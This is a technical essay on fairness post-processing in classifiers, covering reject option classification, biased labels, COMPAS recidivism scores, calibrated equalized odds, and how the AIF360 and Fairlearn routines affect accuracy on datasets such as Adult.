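Parity closes a gap of 0.30 in selection rates but opens gaps of 0.30 in true positive rates and about 0.19 in false positive rates. Reject option classification could not make these changes itself, because every score is 0 or 1 and so no one falls in a band with θ below 1. But no method can reach parity here with fewer errors.

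Selecting any other share between 20% and 50% of each group also gives 85% accuracy, but the errors affect different people. At 50%, every actual positive is approved, along with 37.5% of the second group's negatives. Selecting 20% is levelling down, because the first group loses 60% of its deserved approvals and the second group gains nothing.

Some gaps in selection rates have legitimate explanations. Women may have a lower admission rate at a university because more of them apply to competitive programmes such as medicine. Kamiran and colleagues divide the overall gap into a part explained by such attributes and a remainder, which they call illegal discrimination. On two census datasets, their method reduced the remainder to almost zero for the attributes they considered reasonable explanations, such as age and working hours. They concluded that it prevents overall and illegal discrimination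 simultaneously. But they define the overall gap as the sum of the two parts, so the overall gap and the remainder can both be zero only if the explained part is also zero. If programme choice still explains an eight-point gap against women after relabelling, equal admission rates imply an eight-point remainder against men.

### Results on three datasets

Adult, a standard benchmark in fairness research, comes from the 1994 US census. Each record describes one person by attributes such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a quarter did, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right about 76% of the time. Deleting the sex column doesn't hide a person's sex, because another column contains the values "husband" and "wife".

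Kamiran and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, the 2001 Dutch census, where the task is to predict occupational status, and Communities and Crime, which covers US communities and their violent crime rates. They grouped the data by sex in the two censuses and by race in the crime data. For each dataset, they trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

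| | Adult | Dutch Census 2001 | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 16,281 | 15,150 | 1,994 |
| Gap in recorded labels | 19 points | 30 points | 43 points |
| Range of accuracy as the gap closed | 81.5–86.5% | 77–85% | 74–84% |
| Best accuracy at a 5-point gap, their methods | 84.8% | 79.2% | 77% |
| Best accuracy at a 5-point gap, earlier methods | 84.5% | 78.1% | 67% |

Raising θ from 0.5 to around 0.9 closed the gap in selection rates on all three datasets. The accuracy ranges cover logistic regression, alone and combined with a decision tree, so complete parity lowered accuracy by at most five points on Adult, eight on the Dutch census and ten on the crime data. This upper limit rises with the size of the gap, as the formula for accuracy loss would suggest. The formula also gives roughly the right loss on Adult. Logistic regression has a gap of about 17 points on that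 dataset, and a third of the people are women, so closing the gap means flipping the decisions for between 6% and 11% of people. At a loss of 0.4 correct decisions per flip, accuracy falls by two to five points.

The new methods beat earlier ones, which alter the training data or the learning algorithm, by only 0.3 points on Adult and 1.1 on the Dutch census. The advantage reaches ten points only on the smallest dataset. Each figure is also the best of several results, and there were three versions of the new methods to choose from. One version relabels the cases on which several classifiers disagree. On the crime data, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour classifier disagreed about 37% of the communities, and relabelling those removed the gap.

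The remaining version is based on situation testing, a procedure in discrimination law that compares how a decision-maker treats matched applicants from different groups. It finds the men most similar to each woman in the critical region and gives her the label that most of them have. This singles out people whose labels differ from those of their peers, and Kamiran and colleagues think it would be easier to defend in court. It was about as accurate as the basic method, but took 78 seconds on the Dutch census, compared with eight for the basic method. It may also need a wider critical region, since it leaves some borderline labels unchanged.

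### Equal probabilities, unequal decisions

An institution can choose θ by trying several values on held-out cases and counting the decisions. Software libraries automate this search. The institution might instead adjust the model until the average predicted probability is the same in both groups. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) showed why the second approach fails in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*.

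Two groups can have the same average score but different selection rates, mainly because an average does not determine how many people clear a threshold. If every man has a score of 0.6, while half the women have 0.9 and half have 0.3, the average is 0.6 for both sexes, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all the men and only half the women. Equal averages would produce equal selection rates only if the institution made each decision at random with the stated probability. A model's probabilities may also describe an idealised population, as those of naive Bayes do when features overlap.

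Kamishima and colleagues compared the two kinds of parity on versions of Adult and the Dutch census. For parity in decisions, they ranked each group by score, set each group's threshold to produce the same selection rate, and searched for the rate that best fitted the data. Unlike the original method, this lets the two thresholds be different distances from 0.5. The gaps below are men's selection rates minus women's, in percentage points.

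| Model | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Dutch: accuracy | Dutch: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unadjusted | 82.0% | 34.8 | 78.7% | 15.9 |
| Naive Bayes, parity in probabilities | 82.0% | 16.0 | 80.8% | 34.6 |
| Naive Bayes, parity in decisions | 83.7% | 0.2 | 76.5% | −0.2 |
| Logistic regression, unadjusted | 86.2% | 17.2 | 81.9% | 17.1 |
| Logistic regression, parity in decisions | 84.0% | 0.0 | 77.8% | −0.1 |

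Equalizing probabilities left a gap of 16 points on Adult and more than doubled the gap on the Dutch census. Part of that increase may have occurred because the unadjusted model did not use sex, while the adjusted one learned separate patterns for men and women. Equalizing decisions removed the gap in both datasets.

Reject option classification also raised the accuracy of naive Bayes on Adult, because the new thresholds happened to correct a model that predicted high incomes too often. The unadjusted model predicted a high income for 32% of people, when only 23.5% had one. The adjusted model predicted it for 16%, and the share of high earners it identified fell from 80% to 50%. Logistic regression didn't have that fault, and achieving parity lowered its accuracy by 2.2 points on Adult and 4.1 on the Dutch census. The loss on Adult is bigger than it seems, because unadjusted logistic regression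 is less than ten points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

### Is a loss against biased labels a real loss?

These losses are all measured against labels that the method assumes to be biased. If a prejudiced manager turned down a qualified woman, the records list her as unqualified, and a model that correctly selects her is marked wrong. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* goes further and argues that if accuracy encodes past unfairness, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a tautology, because it sets fairness against unfairness.

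Testing this reply requires labels that are less biased than the training labels, so Kamiran and colleagues used two Dutch censuses. They trained on 99,772 records from the 1971 census, in which the gap between men and women in economic status was 59 points. They tested on the 2001 census, in which the gap was much smaller (the paper gives both 24% and 28%). This time accuracy rose with θ until the gap in predictions had shrunk to about 20 points, and then fell.

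The result shows that relabelling can compensate for outdated labels, and that it starts to reduce accuracy once it goes much beyond the gap in the new labels. It is weaker evidence of prejudice in the records. The 1971 census may have recorded women's economic status quite correctly, but women's position changed over the next thirty years, so almost any adjustment in their favour would have helped a model trained on 1971 data to predict the 2001 labels.

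Kamishima and colleagues ran a cleaner test on artificial data. They generated fair labels that were independent of group membership and unfair labels that also depended on two features linked to group membership, then trained classifiers only on the unfair labels. Logistic regression matched 98.4% of the unfair labels and 89.4% of the fair ones. With thresholds set for parity in decisions, it matched 93.3% and 92.2%. An institution that had only the unfair labels would have measured a 5.1-point loss in accuracy, even though agreement with the fair labels rose by 2.8 points.

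Similar evidence comes from data on real people. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used a dataset of 856 school students that contains both their actual results and other people's guesses about them. The researchers trained models on the guesses, which they took to be more biased. As the models became fairer, they predicted the guesses less accurately and the actual results more accurately. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so an ordinary benchmark could rank fairness methods in the wrong order. The finding needs repeating elsewhere because the sample is so small.

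The reply works best where labels record opinions, such as a manager's ratings. The Adult dataset records whether someone earned more than $50,000, which is a fact even if labour market discrimination contributed to it. A prediction of more than $50,000 for a woman who earned $40,000 is wrong, whatever she ought to have earned. The objection that actual income is the wrong thing to predict is an argument for choosing another target.

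Wrong labels can have a large effect on fairness. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. Changing even a modest share made the resulting models noticeably less fair, and had a considerably stronger effect than removing members of the group from the training data. However, *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that wrong labels leave people's features and groups unchanged, so a given model has the same gap in selection rates on biased and unbiased data. An institution that distrusts its labels can therefore still trust the measured gap, but not the measured accuracy.

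Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when a fairness constraint on biased data leads to the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels. In one of their models, a random share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels turn negative. If the share is large enough, refusing the whole group appears most accurate. Equal opportunity rules that out unless the institution also refuses everyone in the other group, which would cause many more errors. The flips also leave true positive rates unchanged, because the remaining positives are a random sample of the original ones.

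They proved that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if several conditions hold. The best classifier must select the same share of each group and make random errors at the same rate in both, which implies that their true base rates are equal. The labels must not be too noisy, and the disadvantaged group must not be too large. If that group is at most a third of the population, an error rate below 25% is low enough, as long as not all positive labels are wrong.

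Equalized odds fails the same test. Suppose the best classifier predicts every true label correctly. It approves people in the disadvantaged group whose positive labels were changed to negative, so they count as false positives in the biased data. Its false positive rate on that data is then above zero in the disadvantaged group and zero in the other, so equalized odds rules it out.

Reject option classification aims for demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl also judged inadequate, using a counterexample in which positive cases were missing from the data. Sharma and Deshpande later derived the exact conditions under which parity recovers the best classifier, and these are easy to meet when the only problem is wrong labels. Wrong labels don't change anyone's features, so the best classifier still selects the same share of each group and satisfies parity. If the disadvantaged group is a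 share r of the population, a share ν of its positive labels are wrong and the best classifier errs at rate δ, the condition reduces to 2rν(1 − δ) < 1 − 2δ. With groups of equal size and an error rate of 10%, parity recovers the best classifier as long as fewer than 89% of the positive labels are wrong.

Sharma and Deshpande caution that such simple models cannot represent historical bias faithfully. The most demanding assumption is that the true base rates are equal. Biased labels alone cannot establish this, because a gap in the records may come from wrong labels, a real difference or both. Establishing it requires outside evidence, such as the studies Blum and Stangl cite showing that groups commit certain crimes about equally often but are arrested for them at sharply different rates.

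## Recidivism scores: equal error rates against equally reliable predictions

COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, so a false positive can mean jail for someone who would not have reoffended. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race, and judges consult the scores when deciding whom to detain before trial. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims have support in the data. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants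 with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of black defendants reoffended.

### What equal error rates do to a prediction's meaning

Suppose a court adjusts its predictions until the true positive rate is 0.70 and the false positive rate is 0.30 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. Half of one group would reoffend, and a fifth of the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
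| Predicted to reoffend, would reoffend | 350 | 140 |
| Predicted to reoffend, would not | 150 | 240 |
| Predicted not to reoffend, would reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Predicted not to reoffend, would not | 350 | 560 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 37% |
| False omission rate | 30% | 10% |

Equalized odds holds exactly here, but a prediction of reoffending is right 70% of the time in one group and 37% in the other. The false omission rate, the share of people predicted not to reoffend who do, is three times as high in the first group as in the second.

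By Chouldechova's equation, raising the second group's positive predictive value to 70% at the same true positive rate would lower its false positive rate to 7.5%, compared with 30% for the first group. This would recreate the kind of gap ProPublica objected to.

### Calibrated equalized odds

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, asked how much of equalized odds can survive if the scores must stay calibrated in each group. They measured errors on the scores themselves. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people who do not reoffend, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people who do. For a calibrated score in a group with base rate p,

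generalized FNR = (1 − p)/p × generalized FPR

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that an imperfect calibrated score cannot equalize both error rates between groups whose base rates differ. It can equalize only one of them, or one weighted sum of the two.

The user of the method, known as calibrated equalized odds, picks one such cost to equalize. The group with the higher cost keeps its scores, on the assumption that nobody can improve them. In the better-served group, each person has a probability α of losing their own score and receiving the group's base rate instead:

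α = (cost in the worse-served group − cost in the better-served group) / (cost if everyone in the better-served group received the base rate − cost in the better-served group)

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and people who do not reoffend have average scores of 0.35 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.40 would raise the second average by 0.15. Matching the first group takes an increase of 0.10, so α is 0.10/0.15, or two thirds.

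| | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized false positive rate | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Generalized false negative rate | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

The scores stay calibrated, because 40% of a random sample of the second group will reoffend. But the judge can now learn only the defendant's group from a score of 0.40. The method closes the gap by discarding the model's individual predictions for two thirds of the second group, without improving predictions for anyone in the first. It also widens the gap in generalized false negative rates from 0.025 to 0.175.

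This is levelling down, and Pleiss and colleagues proved that it is unavoidable if the scores must stay calibrated. Within one group, either generalized error rate of a calibrated score determines the other, so no calibrated method can meet the same condition with fewer errors. Another method might be less arbitrary in choosing who loses their score, but the group as a whole would be no better off.

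Equal averages do not ensure equal decisions either, as Kamishima and colleagues found for selection rates. If the court in the example detains people with scores above 0.5, it releases everyone whose score became 0.40. The second group's actual false positive rate then falls by two thirds, even though its generalized rate rose. If that group already had fewer wrongful detentions, the gap between the groups widens.

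Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how someone could use this effect to discriminate. Suppose 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone whose risk score exceeds 30%. A malicious designer gives black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40% but gives every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the court detains some black defendants and no white defendants. The researchers had no evidence that any organization had done this on purpose, but carelessness about which data to include could have a similar result.

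Pleiss and colleagues found that they could not equalize the generalized false positive rate on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. A calibrated score cannot have a generalized false positive rate above the group's base rate, which is about 39% for white defendants in the Florida data. Black defendants who did not reoffend already had a higher average score than that, so even replacing every white defendant's score with the base rate would not have closed the gap. Post-processing and training with a constraint could both achieve ordinary equalized odds, but the resulting scores were no longer calibrated.

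The method did work on two other datasets. On Adult, the researchers wanted to avoid underestimating women's incomes more often than men's, so they equalized generalized false negative rates by withholding information about men. This widened the gap in false positive rates and raised the overall error. On records of 906 adults with and without heart conditions, they compared middle-aged people with seniors and weighted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives. The two groups' combined weighted errors were nearly equal from the start, so the method had little to change. This was the only one of the three cases in which the method lost little accuracy, and the two groups still had different mixtures of errors.

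The pattern follows from the formula for α. The method cannot be used when the worse-served group's scores are hardly better than a constant prediction, and it discards more information when base rates differ widely. Pleiss and colleagues advised practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates in most cases, and to reduce the disparity by collecting better data on the worse-served group.

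### The cost in public safety

An institution that chooses equal error rates over a single standard of risk will see more of the outcome it is trying to prevent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for pretrial detention, using data on 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County. They counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. Because COMPAS scores are coarse and not tailored to the county, they trained their own risk model, which did not use race. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. A randomly chosen reoffender scored above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

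Each rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The best unconstrained rule applies one threshold to everybody. Equalizing false positive rates, like equalizing selection rates, requires a separate threshold for each race. A fixed false positive rate limits how many defendants the court may detain who would not have reoffended. The riskiest defendants are the most likely to reoffend, so the court should still detain them first within each race.

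They fitted the model and thresholds on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Constraint | Low-risk share of detainees | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

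"Low-risk" defendants here are those the single threshold would have released. Among 1,000 defendants, equal detention rates would put about 51 such people in jail and release 51 riskier ones in their place. The losses under full equalized odds would be at least as large as those under equal false positive rates, because equalized odds adds a second condition. The crime figures are relative increases, so the number of additional victims depends on how much violent crime released defendants commit under the single threshold.

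The single threshold also has a drawback, since it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%. Such disparities can arise even when two groups have the same average risk, if one has more high-risk people.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues left the choice to policymakers but noted a legal argument for the single threshold. Under race-specific thresholds, a court may release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one, and US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to such a rule. The estimates are based on arrests, which can exaggerate differences in offending where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily. The researchers thought this was less of a problem for violent crime, because the racial distribution of arrests matches what victims report.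 The estimates also leave out long-term effects and the greater harm of detaining, for example, a sole parent.

A court could reduce wrongful detention without race-specific thresholds by raising the threshold for everyone, improving the risk estimates, or replacing jail with community supervision. Supervision would make each false positive less harmful.

### Four small gaps and a large one

If exact equality cannot be achieved, an institution might accept small gaps on several criteria at once. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* tested this on 5,278 black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. The aim was to keep the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value no larger than 0.05 while losing as little accuracy as possible.

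The method first finds the best operating point for each group among those that thresholds and random choices can reach. Limiting the gap in positive predictive value between groups makes this harder, because that value is a ratio and the limit is therefore not linear in the error rates. The researchers instead fixed a target value, required both groups to be within 0.025 of it, and solved the resulting linear program. They repeated this for 1,000 targets and kept the best solution. The method then combines thresholds with random flips to reach the chosen points, using as few flips as possible.

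A small neural network produced the scores. The researchers trained it on 30% of the data, fitted the adjustments on 35% and tested on the remaining 35%, with 50 random splits. They also computed an "oracle", which chooses its operating points using the test outcomes. It could not be used in practice, but it indicates the best accuracy the constraints allow.

| Test results on COMPAS | Unadjusted | Equalized odds only | Study's method | Oracle |
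|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gap in positive predictive values | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Gap in false omission rates | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The method came within one point of the oracle, so most of its seven-point loss in accuracy comes from the constraints and very little from how it enforces them. In addition to changing thresholds, it randomly flipped the predictions for about 6% of defendants. In the column for equalized odds alone, an earlier post-processing method shrank the gaps in error rates and lost only one point of accuracy, but it doubled the gap in positive predictive values. Also limiting that gap lowered accuracy by about six more points.

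Meanwhile, the unconstrained gap in false omission rates grew from 0.03 to 0.15, probably because the rule now rarely predicts reoffending. When a rule gives nearly everyone a negative prediction, each group's false omission rate approaches its base rate, so the gap between the false omission rates approaches the gap between the base rates. For example, with base rates of 51% and 39%, true positive rates of 32% and 35% and false positive rates of 11% and 6% would keep all four constrained gaps within 0.05. The rule would then give about four fifths of each group a negative prediction, and 44% of those predictions would be wrong in the first group and 31% in the second.

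Constraining false omission rates shifts disparities to the measures left unconstrained. The researchers often found no solution at a tolerance of 0.05, so they dropped the limits on selection rates and false positive rates and allowed gaps of up to 0.10 in the other three measures. On COMPAS, accuracy was 0.65, with a gap of 0.11 in false positive rates and 0.15 in selection rates. The result was much worse on ACSIncome, a dataset of 1.66 million people from a 2018 US census survey, used to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. With five racial groups, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and the largest gap in false positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.57. All three constrained gaps stayed close to their limit.

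### Calibrated scores with equal decisions

The impossibility results apply when one output has to satisfy both conditions. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) proposed calibrating the scores and equalizing the error rates of the decisions made from them.

For example, in the first group of 1,000 defendants, everyone with a positive prediction gets a score of 0.70 and everyone else gets 0.30. In the second group of 1,000, the scores are 0.37 and 0.10. Each score is calibrated because it equals the share of defendants with that score who reoffend. A court that applies a threshold of 0.35 to everybody reproduces the original predictions, with a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in both groups.

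At a threshold of 0.5 the same construction fails, because nobody in the second group would score high enough. Reich and Vijaykumar proved the general condition, which is that in every group the positive predictive value must be at least the threshold and the false omission rate must be below it. How the decision-maker weighs false positives against false negatives determines the threshold. More informative data make the condition easier to meet.

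Their algorithm finds the error rates with the lowest loss that satisfy this condition and that both groups can reach. It then reassigns scores, partly at random, so that they produce those rates, remain calibrated and stay as close as possible to the originals. On the Broward County data, with a threshold of 0.54 for the high-risk label, it eliminated the difference in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues could not do this because they required people who did not reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and an average depends on every score. Reich and Vijaykumar required only that the same share of these people in each group score above one threshold.

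They measured the loss of accuracy in a simulated lending decision, using a US household survey with more than 1,800 features. The model predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The lender approved only applicants with at least about a 90% chance of paying, and they aimed for an equal true positive rate for people with and without education beyond secondary school.

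| | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no fairness rule | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| All features, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| All features, equal true positive rates and calibrated scores | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Sensitive features removed, no fairness rule | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

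Equalizing the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and keeping the scores calibrated did not raise it further. Removing sensitive features, a common alternative, raised the loss by 14% and made creditworthy applicants in both groups less likely to get a loan.

Even when scores are calibrated in this sense, the decisions are not equally reliable, because positive and negative predictive values still differ between groups, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. In the example, a judge can tell the difference from the scores 0.70 and 0.37, but not from the label "high risk" alone. The error rates are also equal only at the intended threshold, so a court that used the same scores with different thresholds for bail and sentencing could have equal error rates in only one of the two decisions. An extension of the algorithm covers a range of thresholds, but its scores are less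 accurate and a solution exists in fewer situations.

### If people respond to the rule

The conflict also assumes that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption and let people decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing how an algorithm will classify them. In this model, the positive class consists of people who comply, and a positive decision brings a benefit, such as avoiding an audit. If the benefit is worth r and complying costs a person c, then he or she complies when

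c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

An institution can first equalize the error rates by post-processing, then set r separately for each group so that the same share of each group complies. The base rates then match, so equal error rates also imply equal predictive values, and the two criteria no longer conflict.

In one of Penn and Patty's examples, the cost of complying follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but its mean is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Half of the first group complies when a positive decision brings no benefit. With a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.30, half of the second group complies when the benefit is 2.5, because 2.5 times the difference between the rates (0.4) equals the group's mean cost of 1. For half of each group to comply, the same decision would therefore have to be worth 2.5 units to members of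 the second group and nothing to members of the first.

Penn and Patty proved that unequal stakes of this kind are unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. Otherwise, equal stakes can be enough, but sometimes only if the rule discourages people from complying. They use the result to explain the trade-off and do not recommend the scheme for any particular use.

Penn and Patty's model suits tax compliance or benefit claims better than COMPAS. It requires people to choose their behaviour before the algorithm sees any evidence of it, and they exclude behaviour that has already occurred, such as a criminal record. A defendant's COMPAS score depends heavily on that record, and it predicts reoffending that would happen after the score is given. Applying the scheme to bail would also mean treating defendants with the same classification differently by race, which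 would face at least the same legal objection as race-specific thresholds.

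## Adult income data in the software libraries: objectives, defaults and random flips

The losses calculated so far assume the institution uses the best rule its fairness criterion allows. Most developers call a routine from a software library, and the routine's inputs, objective and default settings can reduce accuracy further. Two popular Python libraries are AIF360 (AI Fairness 360), which IBM developed, and Fairlearn, a community project. Both include a version of Hardt and colleagues' equalized odds method, but they can give very different results on the same model.

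### Equalized odds from labels and from scores

The AIF360 version is in IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018). It takes the true labels, the predicted labels and each person's group, and never uses the scores. A linear program chooses four flip probabilities, p₁ and p₀ for each group, to minimise

(FPR − TPR) in one group + (FPR − TPR) in the other

while keeping both error rates equal. Balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × (TPR − FPR), so this is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. The user cannot choose a different objective.

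Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer works from scores and chooses at random between two thresholds when one is not enough. Under equalized odds, it lowers a group with a higher ROC curve to the common point by ignoring the scores of a random share of its members and deciding those cases with a biased coin.

Fairlearn's user guide demonstrates this on hospital records of diabetes patients, predicting readmission with equal error rates across six racial categories. The fitted rule ignores the score for 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients, and predicts readmission for 51.1% of the patients whose scores it ignores. It uses nearly every score in the two remaining categories, "Other" and "Unknown". In another example, the guide equalizes only true positive rates, between men and women. The rule then predicts at random only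 for women with scores between 0.096 and 0.110 and men with scores between 0.099 and 0.104.

| Equalized odds routine | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Predicted labels | Scores, if the model provides them |
| Objective | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy by default, or balanced accuracy |
| Points each group can reach | The parallelogram from flipping labels | The area between the diagonal and the ROC curve, with dents bridged |
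| Permitted gap in error rates | None | None |

The difference in the first row can have a large effect on accuracy. For the lender with four scores for group B, equalized odds lowered accuracy by 6.0 points using labels and 2.1 points using scores, so about two thirds of the loss with AIF360's routine would come from discarding the scores. The lender could avoid that part of the loss by applying a threshold of 0.25 to group B before passing the labels to the routine.

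Older results from Fairlearn may have the same weakness. Before version 0.7 the routine used only a classifier's labels, and labels remained the default until version 0.10. A benchmark that ran a version before 0.10 with default settings therefore tested label flipping, even if the model produced good scores.

Neither library allows a small gap between groups under equalized odds. Fairlearn added a tolerance in version 0.13, but only for its other criteria. Another package, error-parity, has a routine that does allow a gap, documented in socialfoundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 70% and base rates of 50%, a tolerance of 0.05 on each error rate would let group A operate at (0.25, 0.75) while group B stays at (0.30, 0.70). Overall accuracy would be 72.5%, instead of 70% under exact equality.

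### When the most accurate fair rule approves nobody

If only 20% of each group in that example would repay and the model's error rates stay the same, its accuracy is still 90% in group A and 70% in group B. The best rule under equalized odds now depends on the objective.

| Rule | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.30, 0.70) | 80% | 80% |
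| Equalized odds, maximum accuracy | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 80% | 50% |
| Equalized odds, maximum balanced accuracy | (0.30, 0.70) | (0.30, 0.70) | 70% | 70% |

A lender that maximises plain accuracy will refuse everyone. At (0.30, 0.70), it would approve 14 repayers and 24 defaulters in every 100 applicants, so refusing them all corrects 24 decisions and makes 14 wrong. Refusing everyone satisfies equalized odds perfectly and leaves accuracy at 80%. A developer who checked only accuracy and the fairness gap would conclude that the adjustment had done no harm.

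With a false positive rate of 0.30 and a true positive rate of 0.70, accuracy is 70% at any base rate. Refusing everyone is correct only for the defaulters, so it is more accurate whenever fewer than 30% of applicants would repay. About 24% of people in the Adult data have high incomes, so with a model this weak, predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate there too. Fairlearn's default objective would lead to that result if the model supplied only labels. If the model supplied scores, refusing everyone would be less likely, because the highest-scoring applicants may be more likely than not to repay.

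The unadjusted model is also less accurate than it could be. Refusing everyone in group B alone would raise overall accuracy to 85%, so equalized odds lowers the best achievable accuracy by five points. Comparing the fair rule only with the unadjusted model hides this loss.

Balanced accuracy avoids the collapse, but it weights the two errors according to the base rate, regardless of the harm each does. With a base rate of 20%, maximising it treats a missed repayer as four times as bad as an approved defaulter. On Adult, a missed high earner counts about three times as much as a false alarm. An institution that knows how much harm each error does would do better to weight the errors accordingly, which the routine documented by socialfoundations allows.

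### The reject option search

Kamiran and colleagues centred the band of uncertain cases on a score of 0.5. AIF360's routine searches for the centre as well as the width. By default, it tries 100 centres between 0.01 and 0.99 and 50 widths for each, for a total of 5,000 settings. It calculates each setting's fairness gap on a sample with known outcomes, keeps the settings with a gap between −0.05 and 0.05, and returns the one with the highest balanced accuracy. The current AIF360 documentation lists the same defaults. Holistic AI, another library, also uses balanced accuracy to choose among settings.

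The user can define the gap by selection rates, by true positive rates, or by the "average odds difference", which averages the differences in true and false positive rates. Differences with opposite signs cancel in this average. If the disadvantaged group's true positive rate is ten percentage points lower and its false positive rate ten points higher, the average is zero, even though both error rates are higher for that group. A result within ±0.05 on this measure can therefore be far from equalized odds.

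A demonstration of the routine used logistic regression on three datasets and fitted the settings for selection rates on a separate validation sample. The results below come from the test data. Each gap is the disadvantaged group's selection rate minus the other group's, in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | Balanced accuracy before | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 74.2% | 59.7% | −35.8 | −3.4 |
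| Adult, race | 74.2% | 62.0% | −22.8 | 0.1 |
| German credit, sex | 65.2% | 64.6% | −0.3 | 4.1 |
| German credit, age | 65.2% | 63.2% | −32.3 | −10.4 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.7% | 67.5% | −27.2 | −3.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.7% | 65.1% | −24.9 | 5.8 |

Balanced accuracy fell by 14.5 points when the routine closed the gap between men and women on Adult, but by only 0.3 points when it closed a gap of 27 points on COMPAS. The thresholds explain much of the difference. On Adult, the unadjusted model predicted a high income for anyone with a score above 0.267. The routine set a band centred on 0.505 and extending 0.182 on either side, which gave women a threshold of 0.323 and men one of 0.687. Because both thresholds were higher than the original, the routine closed the gap by levelling down, without giving any woman a new positive prediction.

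Demographic parity does not require this. Lowering the women's threshold below 0.267 and raising the men's by less would also narrow the gap, and would keep both closer to the threshold that worked best without a constraint.

The demonstration fitted the routine to Adult six times, once for each combination of two attributes and three definitions of the gap. Every search returned a centre of 0.505, the lowest grid value above 0.5. The most likely explanation is that the search never tested lower centres. Omitting them would have done little harm on COMPAS or the German credit data, where the best unconstrained thresholds were already above 0.5. AIF360's source code defines band widths for centres on both sides of 0.5, so an error in an earlier version may be responsible. A developer can test for this error by checking whether the routine ever returns a centre below 0.5 on data where positives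 are rare.

The Adult model was also unusually crude. It used only race, sex, age in decades and years of education, so many people had identical scores and each threshold change altered the predictions for large groups of them at once. But Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues also found, in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018), that AIF360's reject option routine reduced balanced accuracy on Adult. They averaged results over 25 random splits of the data and required the ratio of selection rates to be between 0.8 and 1.25.

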